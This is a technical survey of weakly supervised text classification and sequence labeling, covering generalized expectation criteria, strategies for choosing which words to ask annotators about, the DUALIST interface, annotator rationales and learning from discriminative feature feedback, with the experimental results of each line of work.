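Some tasks require a class for every word in a text instead of one for the whole document. In an apartment advertisement, for example, a program may have to mark which words give the rent, the size or the address. Neighboring words often belong to the same field, so researchers use a *conditional random field*, a model that assigns a probability to an entire sequence of labels. *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields* (Mann and McCallum, 2008) extended GE to these models. Its GE term averages the model's predictions over every place where a word occurs, so the word can have a different label in some of them. The word "address" usually belongs to the address field, but in "please include the address of this rental" it is part of the contact information.

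They tested the method on Craigslist advertisements with 33 labeled words, three for each of eleven fields. Each word's reference distribution assigned 99 percent of the probability to the word's most common field. Without any fully labeled advertisements, GE labeled 66.9 percent of the words correctly, compared with 53.7 percent for an earlier method that used the same labeled words. When both methods also had information about which words occur in similar contexts, the earlier method was more accurate, with 71.5 percent correct compared with 68.3 percent for GE.

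Accuracy rose from 68.3 to 73.0 percent when Mann and McCallum replaced the 99 percent rule with more accurate reference distributions, taken from about 2,500 labeled occurrences of the 33 words. But covering more words helped more than estimating each word's proportions precisely. With 1,000 labeled occurrences in total, accuracy was nearly 76 percent when they were spread over 99 words and 72 percent when they were spread over 33. However, using a single labeled occurrence per word did much worse than knowing each word's most common field, because that occurrence may be unusual.

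Training with GE is slower than ordinary training of conditional random fields. For a text of n words and s possible labels, the standard algorithm takes time proportional to n·s², because it considers every pair of labels at each pair of neighboring words. A GE term also requires the joint probability of each pair and the label of "address" elsewhere in the text. Computing this takes a separate pass for each label, so the time grows with n·s³. With 12 labels, the main computation takes roughly 12 times as long. For a task with 44 parts of speech, Mann and McCallum thought this would take too long, so they used a simpler classifier that labels each word independently.

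The GE objective is also not convex, even for document classifiers, so gradient-based training may stop at a solution that is not the best one. Suppose ten posts contain "puck" and the target is 90 percent hockey. One set of weights puts only the first post in baseball, and another puts only the second there. Both match the target, but if the model is more certain about the baseball post than about the others in each case, averaging the two sets of weights can put both posts in baseball and lower the hockey share to about 80 percent. This could not happen if the objective were convex, because the average of two perfect solutions would also be perfect. The starting weights can therefore affect the result, and Mann and McCallum found that conditional random fields became more accurate when training started from the weights of a simpler GE classifier.

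They also describe a degenerate solution that occasionally appears when the only constraint is on overall class proportions. If the target is 50, 35 and 15 percent for three classes, a model can match it by giving every document exactly those probabilities. It then assigns every document to the first class. To prevent this, they made each prediction more extreme before averaging, so that giving every document those probabilities no longer matches the target. Constraints on several words with different targets also make this solution harder to reach, because documents with different words need different averages.

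### Other ways to impose constraints

*Constraint-driven learning*, which Chang, Ratinov and Roth introduced in 2007, constrains individual outputs. One rule for the apartment advertisements was that every field must be at least three words long. For each unlabeled text, the current model lists its few best labelings, ranked by their probability and a penalty for broken rules, and is then trained on them. The method requires some fully labeled texts. The rules can also be used after training to correct the model's output. With ten labeled advertisements, accuracy was 70.9 percent without this correction and 74.7 percent with it, compared with 72.6 percent for GE. Mann and McCallum warn that the comparison is inexact because the two systems used different rules and different labeled samples.

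Liang and colleagues proposed *learning from measurements* in 2009. A measurement is a value, possibly with some error, of a quantity that depends on the unknown classes. Examples are the label of one post and the proportion of hockey posts among those containing "puck". According to Mann and McCallum, the aim was to cover many types of weak supervision with one concept and to use active learning to choose which measurement to request next. Such a system could in principle compare the value of asking about a word with that of asking about a document.

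*Posterior regularization* also constrains averages, but in two alternating steps. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) applies the constraints to the model's predictions about unknown variables, here the classes of the posts. The first step finds the adjusted predictions that satisfy the constraints and are closest to the model's own. If the model gives every "puck" post a 60 percent chance of being about hockey and the target is 90 percent, this step multiplies the odds of hockey by six for each post. The second step retrains the model on the adjusted predictions as soft labels. GE instead changes the weights directly to reduce the penalty. Because the steps are separate, training takes about as little computation as it would without constraints, which is a major advantage for sequences. The *ge classification* documentation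 for the MALLET software package includes a trainer of this type and demonstrates it on baseball and hockey.

### A conflicting result

Settles tested GE while choosing a training method for DUALIST. He gave GE and DUALIST's naive Bayes method the same ten oracle-chosen words per class. The naive Bayes method also made its single pass over the unlabeled documents. The table shows accuracy in percent.

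| Task | GE | Naive Bayes with priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters news | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| University web pages (WebKB) | 22.2 | 67.8 |
| Twenty newsgroups | 49.7 | 70.7 |
| Science newsgroups | 86.9 | 92.8 |
| Autos/motorcycles | 90.8 | 97.6 |
| Baseball/hockey | 49.9 | 96.9 |
| Mac/PC | 50.5 | 90.2 |
| Movie reviews | 68.8 | 72.0 |

GE was also about 40 times slower. Training on the twenty newsgroups took 327 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for naive Bayes. Each labeled word adds a term whose gradient requires another calculation over the unlabeled documents, which is a serious drawback for a tool that retrains while the annotator waits.

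The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. On baseball and hockey, Druck and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 0.954 with 50 words, while Settles reported 49.9 percent accuracy, which a program would get by putting every post in the same class. The number of words can't fully explain the gap, because GE had scored 0.915 with only 10.8 words in total and Settles supplied about 20. The change from macro-F1 to accuracy can't explain it either, since the two measures are close when a classifier does well on two classes of equal size. The results for web pages also conflict, with 0.615 from 17.5 words in one paper and 22.2 percent from about 40 in the other.

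Settles pointed to a known difference between generative and discriminative models. Naive Bayes is *generative*, meaning it describes how documents of each class arise, while logistic regression is *discriminative*, meaning it only learns to separate the classes. Generative models often do better with very little labeled data, and discriminative models with more. Settles likewise found naive Bayes better with 5 to 20 words per class and GE often better above 30, although he did not publish the figures for the longer lists. This difference could explain a gap of a few points, as on the Reuters news, but not why GE performed at chance on baseball and hockey when it reached 90.8 percent on autos and motorcycles, a very similar task.

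A training failure seems more likely. The objective is not convex, so training may have ended in a poor solution on some tasks. On autos and motorcycles, GE trailed by 6.8 points over ten test splits, yet the difference was not statistically significant. GE's accuracy must therefore have varied considerably between splits, which hints at instability. But Druck and colleagues also averaged over ten splits and reported high scores on similar tasks, so non-convexity alone does not explain the poor results.

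The remaining differences are in the words and the settings. Settles used the GE trainer in MALLET and gave 95 percent as an example reference proportion, but he did not list his reference distributions or the strength of his prior. He also removed common words such as "the" and chose the labeled words by a somewhat different rule. An unsuitable setting or a software fault could have produced the low scores, but the published results don't show which. One could test this directly by running the MALLET trainer with the words and settings of the 2008 experiments and then changing one of them at a time.

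## Choosing which words to ask about and how to show them

In most of the comparisons so far, an oracle picked the words using the true labels. A working system has to find such words in a vocabulary of tens of thousands with very few labels. Because the annotator's time is limited, the system should ask about words that are informative and frequent, and that the annotator can judge.

"Puck" meets all three conditions at the start of a session on baseball and hockey. "The" is frequent but belongs to no class, so asking about it wastes the annotator's time. A reserve goalkeeper's surname is too rare, and many annotators wouldn't recognize it. Once the annotator has labeled "puck", a question about "pucks" is easy to answer but adds little. Answerability matters mainly for words, since most words belong to no class.

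### Early selection rules

In 2006, Raghavan, Madani and Jones ranked words by information gain, the measure their oracle used. They computed it from the labeled documents and the unlabeled documents that the current classifier ranked highest. The unlabeled documents add vocabulary, but if the classifier has wrongly given "Tuesday" a large weight, many of them will contain that word, and it will move up the ranking.

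A year later, Raghavan and Allan chose which words to ask about by using words that occur together. Their program puts the 25 top-ranked words of the current model on a stack. It takes the top word, say "puck", and shows the annotator its neighbors, the ten words that most often occur with it in the unlabeled documents. Any word that the annotator marks as relevant, such as "goalie", goes on top of the stack, so its neighbors may be shown next. This continues until the stack is empty or the annotator has judged 100 words. The neighbors of a good word are often good words too, so the annotator can answer many of the questions. The neighbors also tend to be redundant, but Raghavan and Allan's soft labels benefit from this.

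One rule for choosing words in the 2008 experiments with generalized expectation (GE) criteria needs no labels. Latent Dirichlet allocation finds groups of words, or *topics*, that tend to occur in the same documents, and the annotator judges the most prominent words of each topic. This works if the topics resemble the classes. Sindhwani, Melville and Lawrence (2009), in *Uncertainty Sampling and Transductive Experimental Design for Active Dual Supervision*, report poor results on movie reviews, where the classes are positive and negative opinions. The oracle could label an average of only 4.6 of the 50 words, presumably because the topics reflected what the films were about. Training with GE criteria then gave an F1 of 0.623, compared with 0.797 when the words were chosen using the true labels.

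### Which kind of uncertainty to measure

When Melville and Sindhwani compared ways of choosing words to ask about on movie reviews, asking about the words whose class the model was most certain of did much better than asking about those it was least certain of. The latter method, uncertainty sampling, did worse than picking words at random. In a naive Bayes model, a word's class is uncertain if the word is about equally probable in both classes, which is true of "the" as well as of words that the model has not learned yet.

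The reason is mostly that some methods ask more questions that can be answered. In experiments by Sindhwani and colleagues, the oracle could label 100 of 1,500 words and replied "don't know" to the others. In 200 questions on baseball and hockey, uncertainty sampling found about one of the 100 answerable words, random questions found 13 or 14, and questions about the most certain words found 58. Many of those 58 answers must have confirmed what the model had already learned, though some may have corrected words it had tied to the wrong class.

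Sindhwani and colleagues also tried a rule from the statistical theory of experimental design. It picks the words whose labels would most reduce the variance of the model's predictions across all the documents, and it can rank them before any training because the ranking doesn't depend on what the labels are. On the newsgroup tasks it found only 26 to 35 of the answerable words, but they were apparently very good ones, since the classifier did well with them. On movie reviews it did worse than random selection, picking words such as "action" and "drama", which describe a film without indicating whether the reviewer liked it.

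Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009), in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, returned to uncertainty but measured it differently. They worked on sequence labeling, such as marking the fields of apartment advertisements. Ideally, a system would work out how much each possible answer would reduce the model's uncertainty, but that requires retraining the model for every answer to every question. They used a shortcut based on the entropy H of the predicted field at each place where a word occurs. H is zero if the model is certain and about 2.4 if all eleven fields are equally likely. For a word w that occurs n times, the three scores are:

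total(w) = the sum of H over all occurrences of w

weighted(w) = log(n) · total(w) / n

diverse(w) = total(w) · the average dissimilarity between w and the words already labeled

The weighted score is the logarithm of the count times the mean entropy. Three hypothetical words show why it is useful:

| Occurrences | Mean entropy | Total | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
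| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 2.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1.70 |

Mean entropy alone would pick the word that occurs twice, and an answer about it would affect almost nothing. Total entropy would pick the word that occurs 5,000 times, even though the model's uncertainty is already fairly low for most of those occurrences. The weighted score picks the word that occurs 100 times. A word that occurs once scores zero, however high its entropy, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

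The diverse score makes questions like the one about "pucks" less likely. It measures the similarity of two words by comparing the words that occur within three positions of each. A candidate whose average similarity to the labeled words is 0.8 keeps a fifth of its total score.

Averaging the entropies is different from taking the entropy of the average prediction. Suppose a word occurs ten times, and the model is certain that it belongs to the address field in five places and to the contact field in the other five. The average prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, so the word looks worth asking about. The average of the ten entropies is zero, because the model is certain about each occurrence. Druck and colleagues argue that Sindhwani and colleagues' rule resembled the entropy of the average prediction and therefore kept selecting words that don't distinguish the classes.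 This is plausible, but their own experiment can't confirm it, because the published results for a score based on the average prediction are identical to those for word frequency on both tasks, which looks like a copying error.

Melville and Sindhwani made the ideal calculation practical by limiting it to the 100 words whose class the model is most certain of. For each word, their program retrains the model once for each of the two possible answers, measures how well each new model fits the labeled documents, and weights the results by the estimated probability of each answer. This requires training 200 models per round, which is feasible only because naive Bayes trains so quickly. On movie reviews, this *expected utility* rule was clearly better than choosing words by certainty alone.

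### Skipping a question, and the 2009 simulation

None of Druck and colleagues' scores measures whether the annotator can answer a question about a word, so they let the annotator skip words and counted the time for skips separately. They had watched people label data for ten minutes. On average, labeling a word took 4 seconds and skipping one took 2. An annotator who can answer half the questions therefore needs 6 seconds per labeled word. If only one question in ten is answerable, each label takes 4 + 9 × 2 = 22 seconds, so the annotator labels fewer than three words a minute.

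The simulation used these times. In each of ten simulated minutes, the program retrained the model and then asked about words in order of their scores until 60 seconds had passed. An oracle skipped any word whose true fields were too mixed (an entropy above 0.7, roughly an even split between two fields). For comparison, other runs labeled whole advertisements at 0.7 seconds per word. An advertisement has about 115 words, so ten minutes was enough to label about seven advertisements.

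The two tasks were labeling 11 fields in 300 apartment advertisements and 13 fields in 500 references from research papers. The table shows the percentage of words labeled correctly after ten simulated minutes, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| What the annotator labels | How the program chooses | Apartments | References |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole texts | Random | 53.6 | 81.1 |
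| Whole texts | Uncertainty sampling | 57.9 | 83.2 |
| Words | Random | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| Words | Similarity to labeled words | 65.9 | 79.2 |
| Words | Prominent words of topics | 71.4 | 85.0 |
| Words | Total uncertainty | 73.6 | 88.2 |
| Words | Diverse uncertainty | 74.4 | 87.5 |
| Words | Weighted uncertainty | 74.6 | 88.1 |

On the apartment advertisements, labeling random words scored 6.9 points higher than uncertainty sampling over whole texts, and choosing the words by weighted uncertainty added another 9.8 points. On the references, the corresponding gains were 0.5 and 4.4 points. The choice of words therefore accounted for more than half of the total gain on both tasks. The gain from labeling random words also includes the effect of a change in training method. Models learned from words with GE criteria and from whole texts with a method that rewards confident predictions on unlabeled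 data. Druck and colleagues tuned the whole-text method on the test data, which gave it a small advantage.

Well-chosen questions were of limited use without a suitable training method. A simpler method, which treated every occurrence of a labeled word as if a person had labeled it, scored only 60.8 and 66.2 percent, even with words chosen by weighted uncertainty.

The rule based on similarity to labeled words did poorly. It was meant to resemble Raghavan and Allan's search through neighboring words, but it updated its scores only once per simulated minute, while theirs updates the stack after every batch of answers. The result suggests that redundant words are a poor choice for GE training, though the original search might still work with the soft labels it was designed for.

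The uncertainty scores took some time to improve results on the references. Early on, they picked frequent words that the oracle was more likely to skip than randomly chosen ones. Total uncertainty averaged 76.9 percent over the ten minutes, slightly below the 77.6 percent for random selection. Weighted uncertainty averaged 80.3 percent, so it is the safer choice for a short session.

These results depend on an oracle that never mislabels a word by accident and on times from a small preliminary study, but the margin is large. Chang, Ratinov and Roth's constraint-driven method exceeded 88.2 percent on the references only when it had 300 labeled ones, which would take an estimated two hours to annotate. It also used 5,000 more unlabeled references and extra rules for correcting its output.

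### Mixing questions about words and documents

A system that can learn from both words and documents has to decide which to ask about next. Raghavan and Allan's *tandem learning* alternates between them. In each round, it asks the annotator for the classes of two documents and then for judgments on words, until it has asked about 100 words. Raghavan and Allan assumed that judging a document takes five times as long as judging a word, so 100 words should take no longer than 20 documents. With an oracle answering, 12 documents and up to 100 words gave a better F1 than 32 documents alone on three of four collections.

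The number of words worth asking about varied by task. On the Reuters news categories, F1 was 0.634 after 40 word questions and only 0.651 after 100. On the newsgroups, it rose from 0.282 after 40 questions to 0.361 after 80. A fixed number of questions will therefore be too large for some tasks and too small for others.

Sindhwani and colleagues call the general problem *active dual supervision*. Their classifier uses a network that links each word to the documents it occurs in, and spreads labels along the links in both directions. For each question, the program chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, whether to ask about a document or a word. It then picks the document whose class is least certain or the word whose class is most certain. They counted labeling a document as one unit of effort and labeling a word as 0.2.

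On baseball and hockey, 200 questions about documents took 200 units of effort. When 40 percent of the questions were about words, the classifier was just as accurate and the questions took about 130 units. On movie reviews, the best mix was 80 percent documents. On medicine and space, asking only about words gave the most accurate classifier and took the least effort, 40 units. These proportions came from trying many mixes and comparing the results on test data, which a real project could not do in advance.

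Melville and Sindhwani also mixed questions about words and documents, choosing the words by expected utility and asking about a document 36 percent of the time. On movie reviews, this reached 77 percent accuracy with 500 questions, while random questions in the same proportions needed more than 4,000. The first run started with 100 labeled reviews and the random one with 10, but that can hardly explain a difference of 3,500 questions.

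A random choice ignores whether the next word or the next document would help more. Uncertainty scores can't settle this, because the score of a word and the score of a document are on different scales. Attenberg, Melville and colleagues, in *Selective Data Acquisition for Machine Learning*, describe how expected utility can put both on one scale, dividing by the cost of the question:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) · U(answer) / cost

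U is the improvement in the classifier if the annotator gives that answer. Suppose labeling a document takes 10 seconds and should raise accuracy by 0.4 points. Asking about a word takes 4 seconds and should raise accuracy by the same amount if the annotator can answer, which happens half the time. The expected gain is 0.04 points per second for the document and 0.05 for the word, so the system should ask about the word. The formula also covers all three conditions for a good question, since an unanswerable word improves nothing and a rare one improves very little.

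Its weakness is that the system has to estimate P and U from the labels it has, and these estimates are least reliable early in a session, when choosing well matters most. The labels are few at that point, and they are unrepresentative because the system chose unusual documents to ask about.

Very rare classes make this worse. Attenberg, Melville and Provost (2010), in *Guided Feature Labeling for Budget-Sensitive Learning Under Extreme Class Imbalance*, worked with 35,000 web pages, of which about one in eighty had adult content that advertisers wanted to avoid. A model trained on almost no such pages can't pick out the words that would identify them. They proposed giving people a description of the class and asking them to supply words. In a simulation, this worked better than asking about words the system chose, unless supplying a word used as much of the labeling budget as about eight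 answers. But the simulation drew the supplied words at random from the 500 most predictive ones. Real people may run out much sooner, as those in Liu and colleagues' study did when they had to think of words from memory.

### The grid and the columns

Words are short, so a program can show many on one screen and spare the annotator from reading a separate screen for each. How the program arranges the words can also make the questions easier to answer.

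Druck and colleagues built two interfaces. The serial interface shows one word at a time, with several examples of it in context and the model's current prediction for it. The grid interface shows boxes of five words that occur in similar contexts. Such words often have the same label, so the annotator can decide on a field once and apply it to several words. In the apartment advertisements, for example, "water" and "garbage" both indicate the utilities field, and "shopping" and "downtown" both indicate the neighborhood field. The words in each box are ordered by weighted uncertainty. Selecting a word shows the model's prediction and examples from the text in a panel on the right, which helps with words that are hard to judge in isolation.

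DUALIST groups words by class instead. The left side of the screen shows documents, two at a time in Settles's experiments, with a button for each class and an "X" for discarding a document that is too ambiguous. The right side has one column of words per class. An annotator can go down the baseball column and click on "plate", "pitcher" and "bases" without having to switch to thinking about hockey after every word. To skip a word that doesn't belong, the annotator just leaves it unclicked.

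DUALIST fills the columns by ranking words by information gain, much as the 2006 system did, but it uses the whole unlabeled collection with the model's estimated class probabilities. It puts each of the 100 top-ranked unlabeled words in the column of the class where the word occurs most often, and also in the column of any other class where it occurs at least 75 percent as often. Annotators therefore see the model's guess before answering, which speeds up the work but could also encourage them to accept doubtful words.

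This ranking favors words that are already informative under the model, so it can miss words that the model has not connected to any class. Each column therefore has a box where the annotator can type any word, including one not shown in any column. A list at the bottom of the column shows the words labeled so far, and the annotator can remove a label at any time.

DUALIST also lets the annotator choose at any moment whether to label a word or a document. In Settles's user study, people mostly labeled words for the first three minutes and did more work on documents in the last three.

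The 2009 interfaces, which used GE training, took an average of four to six minutes to retrain between rounds. DUALIST usually retrains in a fraction of a second, so it could update the screen after every click. Settles found that updating this often frustrated users, because words they were about to label moved or disappeared. DUALIST therefore keeps the lists still until the annotator clicks a large submit button, which retrains the model and brings up new questions. But later answers in a round can then be redundant. For example, someone who has just labeled "Stanley" may then label "Cup", although a retrained model might have ranked it lower.

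## Marking the words that justify a label

Annotators using DUALIST's columns have to judge a word for every document at once, and many words can't be judged that way. In movie reviews, "not" makes "not worth watching" negative but has no bearing on the verdict in "whether or not you like westerns". An annotator who saw "not" in a column of negative words would be right to leave it unclicked, but the classifier would then miss its importance in the first review. A rationale avoids this problem because it only has to hold for one document.

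The same phrase can support opposite labels. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to mark rationales in movie reviews. One review said the film came together "even with its numerous flaws". One annotator marked the passage as a reason for a positive label, and another marked part of it as a reason for a negative one.

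### Contrast documents

Zaidan and colleagues turned rationales into training data by removing them. For each marked phrase, their program makes a *contrast document*, a copy of the review without that phrase. The classifier should be less sure of the label for the copy than for the original, because the copy lacks evidence that the annotator found important. If x holds the word counts of the original, v those of the copy, and y is the label (+1 or −1), training a support vector machine gets an extra condition:

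y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ), with ξ ≥ 0

μ is the required difference between the two totals. ξ allows training to fall short of it at a cost, which Zaidan and colleagues set separately from the cost of misclassifying a labeled review.

Suppose the only training document is the negative review "not worth watching", and the annotator marks "not". The contrast document is "worth watching". Leaving aside the constant b and the allowance ξ, the smallest weights that satisfy the conditions are:

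| Training | "not" | "worth" | "watching" | Total, original | Total, contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1 | −0.67 |
| With rationale, μ = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |
| With rationale, μ = 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The label alone gives all three words the same weight, so "watching" looks like a sign of a bad film. The rationale moves the weight to "not".

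The difference x − v contains only the marked words. Dividing it by μ gives an artificial training example that ordinary software can handle. For a single marked word, this example is the same as Raghavan and Allan's pseudo-document with r = 1/μ. A linear classifier that uses single words therefore turns the annotator's local judgment into a general one, because the negative weight on "not" also applies to the review about westerns.

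Marking longer phrases reduces this problem. If the annotator marks "not boring" in a positive review, the condition applies only to the sum of the two words' weights. A classifier that also uses word pairs can put the weight on "not boring" itself. Researchers later trained neural networks on rationales too, and these can take more context into account. The annotator marks text, so she doesn't need to know which features the classifier uses.

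Removing the evidence is harder outside text. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 8, which is distinguished from a 0 by its crossing lines. Painting over the crossing would create new shapes that might also affect the classifier's output.

### Accuracy and annotation time

The experiments used 2,000 movie reviews, half of them positive. One of the researchers marked rationales in 1,800 reviews, about 8.5 per review, and the other 200 reviews served as the test set. With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, which removed about a third of the errors. Most of the gain remained when only half of the reviews had rationales:

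| Training reviews | No rationales | Rationales for half | Rationales for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

The unmarked text was useful too. An ordinary classifier did worse when Zaidan and colleagues deleted the rationales from its training reviews, and even worse when they kept only the rationales.

Zaidan and colleagues timed four people on sets of 50 reviews. Marking rationales along with the label took them 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long as labeling alone. The extra time was usually moderate because an annotator has to find the evidence anyway to decide on a label. Zaidan and colleagues considered whole reviews close to the worst case, since the annotator marks eight or nine phrases to support a single yes-or-no answer.

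These figures allow a rough comparison by annotation time. If rationales double the time per review, then labeling 800 reviews and marking rationales in half of them takes as long as labeling 1,200 reviews. This yields 89.2 percent accuracy, compared with 88.5 percent for 1,600 labels alone. For the annotator who took 4.5 times as long with rationales, the same work would take as long as labeling 2,200 reviews, so labeling all 1,600 would be the better choice. The comparison is fragile because the 0.7-point difference amounts to only one or two of the 200 test reviews, and because Zaidan and colleagues did not train on the annotations they timed.

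*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) replaced the contrast documents with a probability model of how an annotator chooses rationales, an idea the 2007 paper had sketched. Training fits the weights to both the labels and the marks, while allowing for an annotator who gets tired, marks carelessly or prefers certain kinds of evidence.

People may not have to do the marking themselves. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that rationales produced by a program helped as much as human ones. This weakens the case for paying annotators to mark movie reviews, though the result may not hold for subjects where no program can find the relevant passages.

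### What an annotator's marks can guarantee

In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) used explicit assumptions about the annotator to derive general guarantees on how many labels rationales can save, which the movie-review results don't provide. They were particularly interested in vague marks. For example, an annotator who marks "filibuster", a good but rare word, in a political article probably means to point to a whole group of words about legislatures.

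In their model, each document is a mixture of topics, which a program has found beforehand by looking at which words occur together. Some topics indicate a class and others are ambiguous. The document's label comes from one of its class-indicating topics, picked at random in proportion to its share of the document. The program doesn't know which topic indicates which class, and has to learn this as follows:

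1. The annotator labels a document and marks one or more words that support the label.
2. The program finds the topics that those words most likely belong to in this document, and adds one to each topic's count for the label.
3. Once a topic has a total count of at least n₀, the program assigns it to its most frequent class, provided that class has at least a share λ of the count. Otherwise the topic remains ambiguous.

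To classify a new document, the program ignores the ambiguous topics. If 30 percent of an article is about legislatures, 10 percent is about baseball and the rest is ambiguous, the probability of "politics" is 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent.

The guarantee allows the annotator to make mistakes, as long as they don't consistently point the same way. Among the documents where the marks select a given topic, the correct class must have a share of at least 2λ and every wrong class a share of at most λ/2. With T topics and L classes, all topics that reach the threshold then get the right assignment with probability at least 1 − δ if

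n₀ ≥ (6/λ) · ln(TL/δ)

The theorem as printed has δ outside the logarithm, but the proof requires it inside. With 200 topics, 20 classes, λ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, n₀ is 271, which is very cautious. Poulis and Dasgupta used a threshold of 2 in their experiments.

Marking words slows the growth in the number of labels needed. If the annotator doesn't systematically avoid any informative topic, and the P class-indicating topics are equally common, the expected number of labeled documents needed for each topic is at most proportional to P · n₀. The number of irrelevant topics affects n₀ only logarithmically, so doubling the total number of topics from 200 to 400 raises n₀ from 271 to just 288.

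Without the marks, even finding an assignment of classes to topics that could have produced the observed labels is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. But this result concerns computing time in one particular model, and a different kind of classifier might still make good predictions from the labels alone.

Poulis and Dasgupta also analyzed linear classifiers for which training reduces the penalty on the weights of relevant words by a factor c. Raghavan and colleagues' rescaling corresponds to c = 100, so the result helps to explain why it works. A standard bound on how much worse a classifier does on new documents than on its training documents then contains a term proportional to

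√((U/c + R) / n)

where n is the number of labeled documents, R is the squared length of a document's relevant part and U that of the rest. Take posts of 100 different words, five of them relevant. Without feedback, U + R is 100. With c = 100, U/c + R is 5.95, so the term is as small with 60 labeled posts as it would otherwise be with 1,000. The calculation assumes that the annotators have marked every word the ideal classifier uses. It also concerns an upper limit on the error, and the actual saving may be quite different.

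In simulations on six text collections, feedback helped most when there were few labels. When there were plenty of labels, marking many weakly predictive words could slightly reduce accuracy.

A study with five people showed how the assumption about mistakes can fail. They labeled 50 posts from five newsgroups and chose words to support their labels. In four groups, the chosen words were better indicators of the class than the words they passed over. In the group for items for sale, the chosen words were worse. On average, a post containing a chosen word belonged to that group with probability 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the other words. Some annotators had confused posts selling things with posts about cars or computer graphics. Such confusion repeatedly produces the same wrong association, which the guarantee assumes does not happen.

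The assumption is also stricter when there are few classes. For an ambiguous topic, every class counts as wrong, so each class's share must stay below λ/2, but the shares have to add up to 1. Since 2λ also can't exceed 1, there must be at least four classes. In a two-class task such as baseball and hockey, the guarantee therefore holds only if the annotator's marks never select an ambiguous topic.

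### Naming a feature that separates two cases

Marking "filibuster" ties the word to one class, at least within the document, but it can be easier to say why one thing differs from another. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, studied a procedure in which the program classifies each new case and justifies its answer by naming a similar case it has seen before. If the answer is wrong, the annotator gives the correct class and a feature that separates the two cases. For example, if the program calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, the annotator can reply that it is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. The feature doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, and this one doesn't, since dolphins also live in water.

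The guarantee requires the following:

- The cases fall into m groups, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish, and all members of a group have the same class.
- For any two groups of different classes, some single feature is true of every member of one and of no member of the other.
- The annotator always gives the correct class and names a feature that separates the two groups in this way.

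The program doesn't know the groups. It keeps a list of rules, each started by one example, and gives the first example's class to anything that fits no rule. Dasgupta and colleagues ran it on a dataset of 101 animals (one of which is "girl") with 21 yes-or-no features and seven classes. The simulated annotator picked a random feature that distinguished the two animals. The first example was a frog, and these are six of the program's mistakes:

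| New animal | Prediction and similar animal | Correction | Change to the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | Amphibian, like the frog | Other: no backbone | New rule: no backbone → other |
| Girl | Amphibian, like the frog | Mammal: gives milk | New rule: gives milk → mammal |
| Herring | Amphibian, like the frog | Fish: no legs | New rule: no legs → fish |
| Sea snake | Fish, like the herring | Reptile: no fins | Fish rule becomes: no legs and has fins |
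| Sea snake (later) | Amphibian, like the frog | Reptile: has a tail | New rule: has a tail → reptile |
| Newt | Reptile, like the sea snake | Amphibian: has legs | Reptile rule becomes: has a tail and no legs |

The program got the sea snake wrong twice because the first correction only narrowed the rule for fish. It made 14 mistakes in all before its rules classified every animal correctly.

Under the assumptions, the program makes at most m² mistakes, where m is the number of groups. Every mistake adds one condition to the rules. There are at most m rules, because all members of a group continue to satisfy a rule that one of them started, so no group can start two. Each rule has at most m conditions, because it begins with one and gains at most one more for each other group. The animal run ended with eight rules, and the frog's group had started none of them, so there were at least nine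 groups and the bound was at least 81 mistakes.

The bound does not depend on the number of features, which can be infinite. The method also handles any decision tree with m endpoints, since each endpoint can serve as a group.

Words fit these assumptions less well than animal traits do. "Goalie" may separate one hockey post from one baseball post, but most hockey posts don't contain it. A feature has to be true of every post in a group, so this group can include only posts that mention a goalie, and the remaining hockey posts need other groups. A collection of text could therefore require hundreds of groups, and with 300 groups the bound is 90,000 mistakes.

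### When the annotator makes mistakes

The 2018 program never removes a condition, so an error can have lasting effects. Suppose the annotator calls a dolphin a fish and says that, unlike the girl, it lives in water. The rule for mammals becomes "gives milk and does not live in water", and the program will misclassify seals until further corrections produce a new rule for them. A rule that started from a mislabeled animal can do more damage, because the features the annotator names against it may not separate whole groups, and the limit of one added condition per group then no longer holds.

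*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) calls such cases *exceptions*. They include errors and real oddities, such as the platypus. The paper first considers giving each exception its own group, but this can require a huge number of groups. Suppose all cases belong to one class, except one that has none of 1,000 features. Any two cases that each have only one feature must go into different groups if those features differ, because no single feature separates both cases from the exception. One exception raises the number of groups from 1 to at least 1,001, and the bound on mistakes from one to about a million.

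Their solution was to wait until several corrections had named the same feature before adding it to a rule, and to delete rules that had clearly gone wrong. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that deletion alone was enough. A rule built from correct answers never needs more than m − 1 added conditions, so the program deletes any rule that reaches m. Each exception can spoil or create only one rule, which costs at most m mistakes. With k exceptions, the total is at most m(m − 1) + mk. If every group has a class of its own, a more complicated method makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes on average. For ten groups, the bounds are:

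| Exceptions | Dasgupta and Sabato | Sabato | Sabato, one group per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 5 | 915 | 140 | 210 |
| 50 | 30,660 | 590 | 480 |

The first column of bounds assumes the worst case, in which all the exceptions may involve the same misleading feature. Dasgupta and Sabato expected exceptions to differ more than that, which would give a lower figure. But the annotators who confused items for sale with cars repeatedly made similar mistakes, so the worst case is plausible.

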